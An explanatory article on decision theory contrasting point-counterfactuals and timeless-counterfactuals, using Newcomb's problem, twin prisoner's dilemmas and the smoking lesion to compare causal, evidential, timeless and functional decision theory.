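# Point-counterfactuals and timeless-counterfactuals in decision theory

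## Newcomb's problem and the origin of the two terms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. In most versions, the agent asks what would happen if it took each option, then compares the answers. Point-counterfactuals and timeless-counterfactuals are two ways of reading that question. A point-counterfactual changes only the act and keeps everything before the moment of choice as it was, including the agent's character and habits of reasoning. A timeless-counterfactual replaces the agent with one of a different makeup, who was going to act differently all along, and also changes whatever depends on that makeup. The two readings give the same advice for most decisions, but they can differ when something in the situation, such as an earlier prediction, depends on what kind of agent is choosing. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which entered philosophy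 in 1969.

### Expected utility, counterfactuals and determinism

An option is something the agent can do. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and it usually depends both on the option and on how the rest of the world stands. Paul Weirich's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He has two options (study or don't) and there are two states of the world that matter (he passes or he fails), which makes four outcomes. The utility of an outcome is how good it is for him. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if he takes that option:

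EU(study) = P(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × U(study and fail)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that passing gives the student 100 units of utility, studying takes away 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30 to 90 percent. He should study, because studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

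In Weirich's example, the student argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does better not to study. This argument is bad because it assumes that studying has no bearing on the result of the exam. The formula requires the probability of passing *if he studies*, and much of the debate in decision theory is about how to understand that "if".

A claim about what would happen if an agent performed some act can be understood as a counterfactual, a statement of what would be the case if something were true that is false or may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", said of a match that nobody struck. Despite the name, the supposition doesn't have to be false. A doctor can say that Jones would have exactly the symptoms he has if he had swallowed arsenic,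 and offer this as a reason to think that he did. Decision theory needs this wider usage because an agent who considers two acts will normally perform one of them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out a difficulty with examples like the match in 1947. The match would have lit only if there was oxygen in the room, the match was dry, the wind was low, and so on indefinitely. Anyone who accepts the counterfactual assumes that those facts stay in place. But nobody can keep *all* the facts in place, since one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman found it hard to say which facts to keep without going in a circle. The choice seems to depend largely on context, as an example of W. V. Quine's illustrates. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Someone thinking of his brutality will say the bomb, and someone thinking of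 the weapons he knew will say catapults. They can agree on every fact about Caesar and Korea and still answer differently, because they are keeping different things fixed. The dispute over Newcomb's problem has much in common with theirs.

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Ted gets his beer. In many physical theories the entailment also runs backwards, from the present to the past. So if Ted had stayed on the sofa, either the world of 1900 would have been different or the laws would have failed somewhere.

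People easily confuse determinism with fatalism and predictability. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas under determinism Ted gets his beer *by* walking to the fridge. A deterministic world may also be too complicated for anybody inside it to predict, while parts of a world without determinism may be very easy to predict. A good predictor of human choices could therefore exist without determinism, though much of the discussion assumes determinism for simplicity.

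### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast which the agent will do. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor forecast one-boxing and is empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

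| | The prediction was one-boxing | The prediction was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The details vary between versions. In Nozick's original, both boxes are opaque and the agent merely has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) replaces this with a record of 90 percent correct predictions, and other versions make the predictor perfect. Many writers call the predictor Omega. *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on the reference website Arbital, adds that Omega never plays with the same person twice, so the agent has no reason to build a reputation for later rounds.

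Some people take only the opaque box because those who do tend to leave rich, while those who take both tend to leave with very little. Others take both because the opaque box is already full or empty, and either way both boxes hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

Each side can also support its choice with an expected utility calculation. With the 90 percent predictor, if the agent's act counts as evidence about the prediction, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. If the probability of a one-boxing prediction is instead the same whichever act the agent performs, two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever that probability is. The two calculations use the same formula for expected utility and differ only in the reading of "if".

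The argument for taking two boxes has the same form as the student's argument for not studying. Philosophers call it a dominance argument, because one option does better than the other in every state of the world. Two-boxers reject the comparison because studying affects the exam, but nothing the agent does today can affect a prediction made yesterday. One-boxers answer that the prediction is still tied to the act, so if the agent had taken one box, the predictor would very probably have predicted it. Both sides make claims about what would have been true if the agent had acted differently.

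According to Weirich, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that the inferior act is correlated with a good state of the world without helping to cause it. The puzzle therefore doesn't require a superhuman forecaster. In more realistic medical cases, a hidden condition causes both an illness and a tempting but harmless habit.

### Two ways of altering Joe's world

In 2009 Anna Salamon restated the problem on the online forum LessWrong to bring out the question behind the dispute. Joe walks into a square. A majestic being flies past his head with a brain scanner, drops two boxes and leaves, and a trustworthy passer-by explains the rules. Salamon asked what Joe should do if he wants the most money. A natural reading turns this "should" into a counterfactual, in which Joe should take one box if he would make more money by doing so.

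But Joe is a deterministic physical system, Salamon continues. If he is about to take both boxes, his present state, along with the state of everything else that can affect him before he acts, already determines that he will. There is no moment at which Joe, with exactly this past, could go either way, so it is unclear which world "if Joe took one box" refers to. To find out what he would have earned, we have to imagine altering the world by a kind of magical surgery, but there are two obvious places to make the cut.

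The first surgery takes place after Omega has left, and changes which boxes Joe takes but not the prediction. The second changes both Joe's act and the prediction. Salamon treats it as equivalent to operating on Joe's brain before Omega leaves, so that the altered brain leads to both a new prediction and a new act.

The two surgeries give very different payoffs for one-boxing. Assume that Omega correctly predicted that Joe would take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and he is going to leave with $1,000. Under the first surgery, he takes only the empty box and leaves with nothing, so one-boxing would have cost him $1,000. Under the second surgery, he opens the opaque box and finds the million, so two-boxing costs him $999,000.

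Joe receives the same amount under both of Salamon's descriptions of the second surgery, but they describe slightly different worlds. If the surgeon changes the act and the prediction but not the brain, Joe takes one box even though everything in him was leading him to take two. If the surgeon changes the brain, Joe himself is different, and the act follows from what he is like. Only this second version matches a timeless-counterfactual.

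Salamon concludes that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which surgery to consider. Most, but not all, of the philosophical literature fits this diagnosis. *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (Carlson 1998) describes the usual view that one-boxing seems rational if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, and that the dominance argument seems to hold if it doesn't. John Martin Fischer had denied this, claiming that a two-boxer could grant that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen differently, and still take both boxes on grounds of dominance. Carlson judges Fischer's argument ingenious but unsuccessful. Salamon's way of dividing the sides stands if Carlson is right, but on Fischer's view choosing a surgery would not by itself settle what Joe should do.

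### Where the terms come from

Chris Leong, also on LessWrong, coined both terms in July 2018, nine years after Joe, in "The Prediction Problem", a post about a stripped-down variant of Newcomb's problem that he now values only as an intuition pump. He described point-counterfactuals as "the agent 'magically' making a different decision at that point", with everything earlier held static, even the agent's decision-making faculties. For timeless-counterfactuals, he supposed that "an agent with a different decision making apparatus encountered this scenario instead".

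Salamon had already written of "timeless" counterfactuals in *Decision theory* (2009), a later post in the series that began with Joe. The post compares three causal graphs of a choice. She took the word from Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which varies the output of an abstract computation. Her scheme treated a different physical makeup as a separate alternative, called "innards". Leong's definition is closer to that alternative than to Salamon's "timeless" one, so the shared word can mislead readers.

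In January 2019, in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong renamed point-counterfactuals "decision counterfactuals" and timeless-counterfactuals "raw counterfactuals", because he thought the new names better showed where the models come from. He described decision counterfactuals as "created by performing world surgery on models of causal processes" and raw ones as "internally consistent counterfactuals". He also slightly changed the definition of raw counterfactuals, which in 2018 had required a different agent. The 2019 version doesn't mention agents and instead requires a consistent model, made by altering or replacing parts of a causal model. Leong also says explicitly that decision counterfactuals are inconsistent, which is a substantive claim that the renaming does not establish.

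Neither pair of names has caught on much outside Leong's posts, but the distinction is much older, and philosophers have discussed it widely in other terms. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed calculating expected utility from the probabilities of counterfactuals such as "if the agent were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". As Weirich explains, the act does not cause the prediction, so on this proposal the probability of the prediction is the same for both acts, and two-boxing has the higher expected utility. This is point-counterfactual reasoning. It became part of causal decision theory, the view that an act should be judged by what it would bring about, with everything it cannot affect held fixed. *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox* (Hunter and Richter, 1978) appeared in the journal *Synthese*.

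The usual term in philosophy is "backtracking". A counterfactual backtracks when a different present implies a different past. For example, an agent who will in fact two-box might face a predictor that is never wrong. The sentence "If I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" is then true if the speaker allows backtracking and false if the speaker forbids it. Causal decision theorists need the reading that forbids it, but according to *Two-boxing is irrational*, it is doubtful that the English sentence has to be read that way.

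Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, connects the issue with determinism. He points out that if the laws are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals cannot imply both that a different choice would have broken no law and that it would have left the initial conditions of the universe unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave their diagnosis of causal decision theory under the heading "Impossible Interventions". Leong made a similar complaint a year later.

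In one line each, the two terms mean the following.

- Point-counterfactual: the act changes at the moment of choice, and everything earlier stays fixed, including the agent's decision-making makeup.
- Timeless-counterfactual: a different agent, one that would act otherwise, faces the situation, and everything that depends on that difference changes to match.

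## Point-counterfactuals: changing the act and holding the past fixed

In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky explains how to evaluate a point-counterfactual, although he criticizes the theory that relies on it. The agent imagines the world as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of nature forward from there. In his example, we ask what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy. We imagine the same world up to Oswald's decision, change the decision, and let events continue. Anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone should conclude that Kennedy would probably have lived.

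In Joe's case, this is the surgery that Salamon places after Omega has left. It changes neither Joe's brain nor the prediction, so he is still the sort of person who takes both boxes, even though he takes only one this time.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gave a more exact version. Take a counterfactual of the form "if A were so, C would be so", where A concerns a particular time. It is true if C holds in every possible world that meets four conditions:

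1. A is true in that world.
2. Its history matches actual history exactly until shortly before the time of A.
3. After the time of A, it obeys the actual laws of nature.
4. During A and the short transition before it, it departs from the actual world only as far as A requires.

Lewis included the transition to avoid absurd jumps. Without it, a match that lay a foot from the striking surface until the moment someone struck it would have to cover that foot instantly. For a choice, the transition allows a different last-second impulse, but not a different character or a different prediction yesterday. A strict point-counterfactual holds everything before the act fixed, so it is slightly more demanding than Lewis's version. The difference doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, because the prediction comes long before the transition.

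Lewis thought these conditions work well for ordinary suppositions about a particular time, which is what an agent choosing between acts needs. He did not think they could serve as a general theory of counterfactuals, because they don't cover suppositions about no particular time, such as kangaroos having no tails, and they rule out time travel by definition. He also accepted that, under determinism, a different act can follow from the same past only if the actual laws fail somewhere, which he called a small miracle.

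### Why the word "if" does not settle the reading

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, retells a case of Frank Jackson's. Fred teeters on the edge of a tall building's roof and then steps back to safety. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another disagrees, saying that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only with a net below him, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Neither claim seems false, but they can't both be true.

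According to McNamara, the context changed between the two remarks. The first onlooker keeps the street below Fred as it was, without a net. The second draws attention to what would have led Fred to jump, and so supposes that there was a net. Lewis called the first kind of reading standard and the second backtracking. The first onlooker's claim is a point-counterfactual. The second shows that a backtracking counterfactual need not be a timeless one, because it changes the street rather than Fred's cautious character.

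Lewis borrowed an example from P. B. Downing in which two friends, Jim and Jack, quarreled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis thought that listeners are right to accept this second argument while someone is pressing it, since people in conversation tend to adopt whatever reading gives a speaker the chance to be right. They soon return to the standard reading, on which Jim somehow gets over his pride and asks despite the quarrel. Lewis also noticed that backtracking sentences sound better with "would have to have been" than with a plain "would have been".

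Newcomb's problem also allows both readings, and Gallow notes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that many people can hear each of them as true.

Causal decision theorists therefore can't argue for their reading from ordinary English, but they don't need to. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, can stipulate which conditional they mean. Brian Skyrms, another founder of causal decision theory, did something similar. According to Gallow, he distrusted ordinary conditionals because they are ambiguous, and defined his own, which hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence.

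Lewis justified this stipulation by appealing to causation. In his analysis, a chain of events connects a cause to its effect, and each event depends counterfactually on the one before it, on the standard reading. If backtracking counterfactuals also tracked causal influence, then by jumping, Fred could have got somebody to put up a net. Jim's case illustrates the same point. Lewis remarked that Jim loses nothing by being proud, because asking Jack for help would be useless anyway.

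Gallow separates causal influence from causing in the everyday sense, using an example of Brian Hedden's. You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other aside and smash the window. Your throw would cause the breaking, and people could fairly blame you for it. But the window breaks whether you throw or not, so you have no influence over *whether* it breaks, and no reason to make the effort. A point-counterfactual picks out influence in this sense, because it compares what would happen under each act.

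### Three ways to write the rule

The oldest version comes from Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper refined it. Write A > O for "if the agent did A, outcome O would follow". The value of an act is then:

U(A) = Σ cr(A > O) × v(O), summed over all outcomes O

Here cr is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, and v(O) is how much the agent values outcome O. The agent should choose an act with the highest U. Evidential decision theory uses the same formula but weights v(O) by the credence in O *given the news* that the agent does A. The Oswald case again shows the difference. Given the news that Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, we should conclude that somebody else did, since Kennedy was certainly killed. It doesn't follow that somebody else *would have* killed him if Oswald hadn't.

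Stalnaker's version works only if there is always a fact about which outcome would follow. In Gallow's example, someone offers you a ticket for $100 that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought it, you would lose either $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you bought the ticket, so "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. You then give both a credence of zero, so buying the ticket has a value of zero and seems as good as keeping your money.

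Lewis's 1981 version avoids this trap. It uses dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full statement of what every available act would bring about. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true and spreads credence over them. In the simple form that Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, use, the value of an act is:

U(A) = Σ cr(K) × v(outcome of A in K), summed over all dependency hypotheses K

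When chance is involved, a dependency hypothesis gives the chance of each outcome instead of a single outcome. If the coin is fair, buying the ticket is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −$99.50, so keeping your money is better.

The student who wonders whether to study makes a good test. One way to fit the earlier numbers is with three dependency hypotheses:

| | He passes either way (credence 0.3) | He fails either way (credence 0.1) | He passes only if he studies (credence 0.6) |
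|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 | 90 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Studying comes to 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.6 × 90 = 80, and not studying comes to 0.3 × 100 = 30, as before. The student's argument for not studying used only the first two columns.

The two formulas agree whenever each act has a definite outcome. The credence that the student would pass if he studied is the total credence in the hypotheses on which he would, 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. If we replace every cr(A > O) in Stalnaker's formula with such a total, we get Lewis's. Lewis thought causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls finding this attitude too ecumenical when he was a young follower of the theory.

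Some differences remain in marginal cases. James Joyce, who defends another version, supposes that you have one more child than you ever actually have, and asks what the chance is that she becomes a dentist. He thinks the facts don't settle even a chance, in which case Lewis's hypotheses would have a gap. Newcomb's problem has no such gap, because the contents of the boxes settle the payoff of each act.

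The third version uses causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. A graph has a variable for each relevant feature, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. An intervention sets one variable independently of its usual causes. This removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rules for the other variables unchanged.

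Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, uses Pearl's firing squad example. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals. Two executioners fire if and only if he signals, and one shot is enough to kill. Suppose the court gave no order, so nobody fired and the prisoner is alive. What if the first executioner had fired? An intervention makes him fire and cuts the arrow from the captain to him. The captain still gives no signal, the second executioner still doesn't fire, and the prisoner dies from a single shot. Someone who backtracks would say instead that the captain must have signaled, so both executioners would have fired.

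Newcomb's problem needs a slightly larger graph. The agent's makeup has one arrow to the prediction and another to the act. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act together fix the payoff. Without any intervention, the probability of a complete course of events is a product:

P(makeup) × P(prediction given makeup) × P(act given makeup) × P(payoff given act and prediction)

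An intervention on the act replaces the third factor with the chosen act and leaves the other factors unchanged. In the graph, the makeup still explains the prediction but no longer explains the act. As *Decision theory* points out, an agent that reasons this way has to treat its act as uncorrelated with the prediction, however good the predictor's record is.

Interventions follow a slightly different logic from Lewis's possible worlds. Suppose now that the court gave the order and both executioners fired. An intervention that makes the first executioner fire also makes his firing independent of the captain's signal, even though he fired anyway. So if he had fired, the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not signaled. He did fire, so it should follow that the prisoner would have died without a signal. But without a signal neither man would have fired, and the prisoner would have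 lived. Stern credits Rachel Briggs with showing in 2012 that this form of inference (if A then B; A; therefore B) can fail for interventions. It fails only when one counterfactual is nested inside another, so the problem does not affect a choice between sums of money.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that interventions could provide a new form of causal decision theory, and Pearl and others have endorsed the idea. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for it and argues that fixing them leads more or less back to the theories of Lewis and Skyrms. If so, the causal graph is mainly a clear way to draw what Lewis's formula already required.

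### The thousand-dollar difference

Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Only two dependency hypotheses matter, one on which the box is full and one on which it is empty. Taking dollars as the measure of value, we have:

U(one-box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(two-box) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every p. An agent who is 99 percent sure that the box contains the million expects $991,000 from two-boxing and $990,000 from one-boxing. For an agent who is 99 percent sure that the box is empty, the figures are $11,000 and $10,000. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the formulas. It can affect the agent's estimate of p, but the same p goes into both formulas because neither act would change what is in the box.

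On a third possible dependency hypothesis, taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring only $1,000. One-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead on this hypothesis and $1,000 behind on the first two, so any agent who gave the third more than one part in a thousand of their credence, with the rest on the first two, would do better to take one box. Causal decision theorists give it no credence, since yesterday's prediction would have to depend causally on today's act. A one-boxer who backtracks treats something very like it as certain, at least when the predictor is perfect. The two sides can agree about the predictor's record and the direction of causation and still disagree about whether this hypothesis belongs in the table.

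McNamara calls the principle behind the two-boxer's answer causal dominance. If an agent is sure that one option will cause them to be better off than another, however the world turns out, they shouldn't choose the other. Lewis's formula guarantees this because it gives both acts the same weights, so an act that does better in every dependency hypothesis has the higher total. The student can't appeal to this principle, because studying does better in the third column of his table.

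The value of p does matter for other purposes, and Yudkowsky describes how an agent can get it wrong. Suppose that two thirds of people take one box, so an agent who hasn't yet considered their own choice starts with p = 2/3. Two-boxing then seems to be worth about $667,667. Tax would take half of any winnings, but the agent can pay $900 to make them tax-free. At p = 2/3, the fee seems worth paying. But if the predictor is never wrong, a two-boxer always finds the opaque box empty and keeps $100 after paying the fee, or $500 after tax without it.

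An obvious repair is for the agent to notice which way they are leaning, revise p, and calculate again. With a perfect predictor, p falls to zero, and the agent gives up the fee but still takes both boxes. So the repair corrects how much money the agent expects to get without changing their answer to Newcomb's problem.

### The case for holding the past fixed

The main argument for point-counterfactuals is that deliberation is about what the agent can affect. According to Gallow, the "causal" in causal decision theory means that the agent should ignore whatever lies outside their control. An agent standing in front of the boxes cannot control what is in them. Choosing as if the contents were not yet settled would be what Lewis calls "managing the news", because the agent would be picking an act for what it indicates rather than what it does.

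*Timeless Decision Theory* puts the two-boxer's argument in terms of knowledge before disputing it. The argument is that you would want both boxes if you knew what the opaque one held, whatever that was, so not knowing doesn't seem to give you any reason to leave $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky describes a case where this way of thinking looks clearly right. A parasite, toxoplasma, makes people enjoy petting cats. In an experiment, 20 percent of the people who pet a kitten have the parasite, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. Someone who treats petting as evidence of infection will avoid the kitten, but the kitten doesn't carry the parasite, so avoiding it has no effect on whether they are infected. A point-counterfactual holds their health fixed, so it gives them no reason to avoid the kitten. Yudkowsky writes that wide agreement about such cases helped causal decision theory replace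 evidential decision theory.

The kitten example is good evidence against treating every correlation as a reason to act. It is weaker evidence about Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to how the agent will choose, while the parasite does not respond to how the person reasons about kittens. Causal decision theorists reply that this difference doesn't matter once the prediction has been made.

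Stern gives a more practical reason for holding circumstances fixed. Pete Carroll, who coached the Seattle Seahawks, lost a Super Bowl after calling a pass on his team's last offensive play. If he wants to call better plays, he should ask what a run would have led to from that exact position, rather than what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run. He can use the answer when a similar position comes up again. This works as long as the position doesn't depend on his habits. If opponents study those habits and line up accordingly, he won't face the same defense once he becomes known for running in such positions.

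One-boxers often point out that they leave with more money. Sandgren and Williamson call this a red herring. Most people who take one box had a full box in front of them, and each would have had $1,000 more by taking both. A two-boxer can admit to envying them and still hold that taking less was a mistake, because the contents of the boxes were already fixed.

Like McNamara, Sandgren and Williamson concede that the rule needs amending for certain bets, devised by Arif Ahmed, about what the agent is determined to do, but they still keep the two-box answer. The argument that persuades them relies on the premises that the agent can't affect the contents of the box and that agents should hold fixed whatever they can't affect when they compare their options. Many one-boxers accept the first premise but reject the second, because they think the comparison should include how the predictor would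 have treated an agent who was going to choose differently.

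## Timeless-counterfactuals: changing the agent and what depends on it

A timeless-counterfactual includes this difference in treatment because it replaces the agent with one who was going to choose differently all along. In Joe's case, the surgery changes his brain before Omega scans it, so Omega fills the opaque box.

Leong's definition leaves open how much else has to differ. The difference might be only in the agent's brain, or it might extend to the upbringing that shaped it and the brains of other people who had the same upbringing. In Newcomb's problem we can ignore these details, because Omega fills the box for any one-boxer, whatever made them one. They matter in other problems, and the three causal graphs that Salamon compared in 2009 help show why.

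### Three variables an agent could set

In *Decision theory*, Salamon uses Pearl's interventions to work out what would happen under each option. For an ordinary question, it is obvious which variable to set. For example, we set the weather to find out how many people would have gone to the beach if last Wednesday had been sunny. It is less clear which variable to set for "What if I took one box?", and Salamon finds at least three plausible candidates.

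The point-counterfactual, in which an agent sets its act, leads to taking both boxes. Salamon identifies it, a little tentatively, with causal decision theory.

An agent can instead set its innards, Salamon's word for the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. The innards correspond to the makeup in the earlier graph, so setting them replaces the factor P(makeup) and does not change the other factors. The act and the prediction both follow from the new innards. An agent that reasons this way concludes that one-boxing innards would have led Omega to fill the box, so it takes one box.

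The remaining candidate is the output of the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* advises agents to choose as though they controlled this output. In Salamon's graph, arrows lead from the output to the agent's act, to the beliefs of anyone who predicts the agent accurately, and to the acts of similar agents in similar circumstances. If the output were "one-box", Omega's simulation of the agent would also one-box, and Omega would fill the box. An agent who follows this advice therefore also takes one box.

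### A twin in another room

Setting the innards and setting the output lead to different choices when the agent faces someone who thinks the same way but has no physical contact with it. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

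A point-counterfactual doesn't change the twin's choice, so defecting is better by $1,000 whatever the twin does. Setting the agent's innards gives the same answer here. Nobody has scanned her brain and nothing passes between the rooms, so a change in her circuitry would have no effect on her twin. But if the agent sets the output of the computation they both run, the twin's choice changes too. She would get $1,000,000 if the computation ended in "cooperate", since both would cooperate, and $1,000 if it ended in "defect".

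A reply under Salamon's post explains how to put the algorithm and the agent's innards in one graph. An arrow leads from the algorithm to the innards, and another from the innards to the act. If we draw the same arrows for the agent's twin, the algorithm is the only link between the two agents. Intervening on one agent's innards cuts the arrow from the algorithm to those innards, which breaks the link. Intervening on the algorithm changes both agents, because both sets of arrows start there.

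MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw a similar distinction for two agents with identical source code. An intervention on an agent's policy, the rule that connects what it observes with what it does, can be physical or logical. A physical intervention changes what one copy of the code compiled to and leaves the other copy as it was, while a logical intervention changes how the code compiles in every case. An agent that chooses its policy using either intervention takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Against its twin, it defects if it uses the physical intervention and cooperates if it uses the logical one.

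So one-boxing doesn't show which variable an agent is setting, and we have to look at cases like the twins to find out. Leong's definition doesn't settle the twins case either. If we replace only the agent, the two players no longer reason alike, which contradicts the description of the problem. We must replace both players if the description has to remain true.

Salamon's agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is likely enough to be running the same algorithm. One commenter on her post would readily cooperate with a literal copy but would defect against most people, because they probably reach their decisions differently.

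### Subjunctive dependence and the rule for choosing

*Timeless Decision Theory* argues that a shared physical cause can't replace the abstract output in these graphs, even though the twins presumably became alike for some reason and identical programs have a common source. In its example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both down to the transistors, but you haven't done the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You should be unsure what each screen will show, but confident that the two screens will match.

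An ordinary causal graph can't represent this state of mind. Once you know the complete physical state of both machines, you learn nothing more from knowing about the factory that made them, so the graph treats the two screens as independent. It gives a probability of 25 percent to each combination of answers, including the two in which the calculators disagree. Yudkowsky adds a variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The variable represents what you don't know about arithmetic, and your uncertainty about it behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. He doesn't claim that the result is an object that acts on calculators.

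Yudkowsky treats the agent's own decision the same way. While the agent is thinking, its reasoning is a computation whose result it doesn't yet know, and a twin or an accurate predictor will arrive at the same result. An agent that follows timeless decision theory (TDT) considers each result this computation could return, works out how good the world would be given that result, and returns the best one.

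Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, calls the underlying relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on that function. A calculator built by humans and one built by aliens on the other side of the universe will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although the machines have no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris had shown something else, a scribe copying its output would have written something else. Correlation alone doesn't count. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

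FDT has almost the same form as causal decision theory (CDT). Write V for the value of the outcome, E for its expected value and do(…) for an intervention. If we leave out anything the agent observes before choosing, the two rules are:

CDT: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(my act = *a*))

FDT: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(the output of my decision function = *a*))

The graph for FDT also needs arrows for subjunctive dependence. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, an agent who follows FDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

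Yudkowsky and Soares consider an objection to this. An agent who knows that she follows FDT can be 99 percent sure that the opaque box is full, so why doesn't she change her mind and take both boxes? They answer that she can't suppose a change of mind without supposing that her decision function returned "two-box". In that case the predictor would very probably have foreseen her choice and left the box empty.

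Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a rule that more closely resembles Leong's definition. Under this rule, the agent would ask what would happen if she used a *different* decision function, rather than what would happen if her own function had a different output. The rule is attractive because a function's output for a given input is a matter of logic, so supposing that her own function had a different output means supposing something logically impossible. They admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such suppositions, but they think the alternative rule doesn't help. The predictor has modeled the agent's actual function, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as though it behaved like the replacement, which is just as impossible.

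This criticism is weaker against Leong than against the rule it was aimed at. Leong's replacement happens before the scan, so Omega scans a different brain and predicts it correctly, which breaks no law of logic. The criticism is stronger in the case of the twins, where no scan transmits the difference from one room to the other.

MacDermott and colleagues raise another problem for FDT, which is how to find out what depends on an algorithm's output. For CDT, a researcher could in principle run an experiment that finds agents similar to you, assigns their acts at random in a way the predictor can't foresee, and records what they earn. To learn the effects of a different physical policy, the researcher would randomly assign decision rules instead. MacDermott and colleagues know of no comparable experiment for FDT, and think one would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

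Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues that TDT has the advantage of being testable. Its followers can try the other act once out of curiosity, and they will get what they had predicted for that act. A causal decision theorist who expects an empty box can try one-boxing and will find a million dollars. Yudkowsky imagines the causal decision theorist replying that the right test is for some force unknown to the predictor to press the one-box button, in which case the box would be empty. Each experiment would come out as its supporters expect because it makes the kind of change they have in mind, so the experiments can't settle which change an agent should consider.

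### The difference from evidence

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends taking one box and cooperating with a twin, so a timeless-counterfactual can look like ordinary reasoning from evidence. The smoking lesion problem distinguishes the two. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking, and 99 percent of people with the lesion get fatal lung cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000.

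Someone who treats smoking as evidence of the lesion will refrain, like the person who avoided the kitten for fear of toxoplasma. An agent who follows CDT smokes, because smoking has no effect on the lesion. An agent who follows FDT also smokes, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor made its forecast by modeling how she decides, so the forecast depends on the output of her decision function. Whether she has the lesion does not depend on that output, because the lesion involves no model of her decision.

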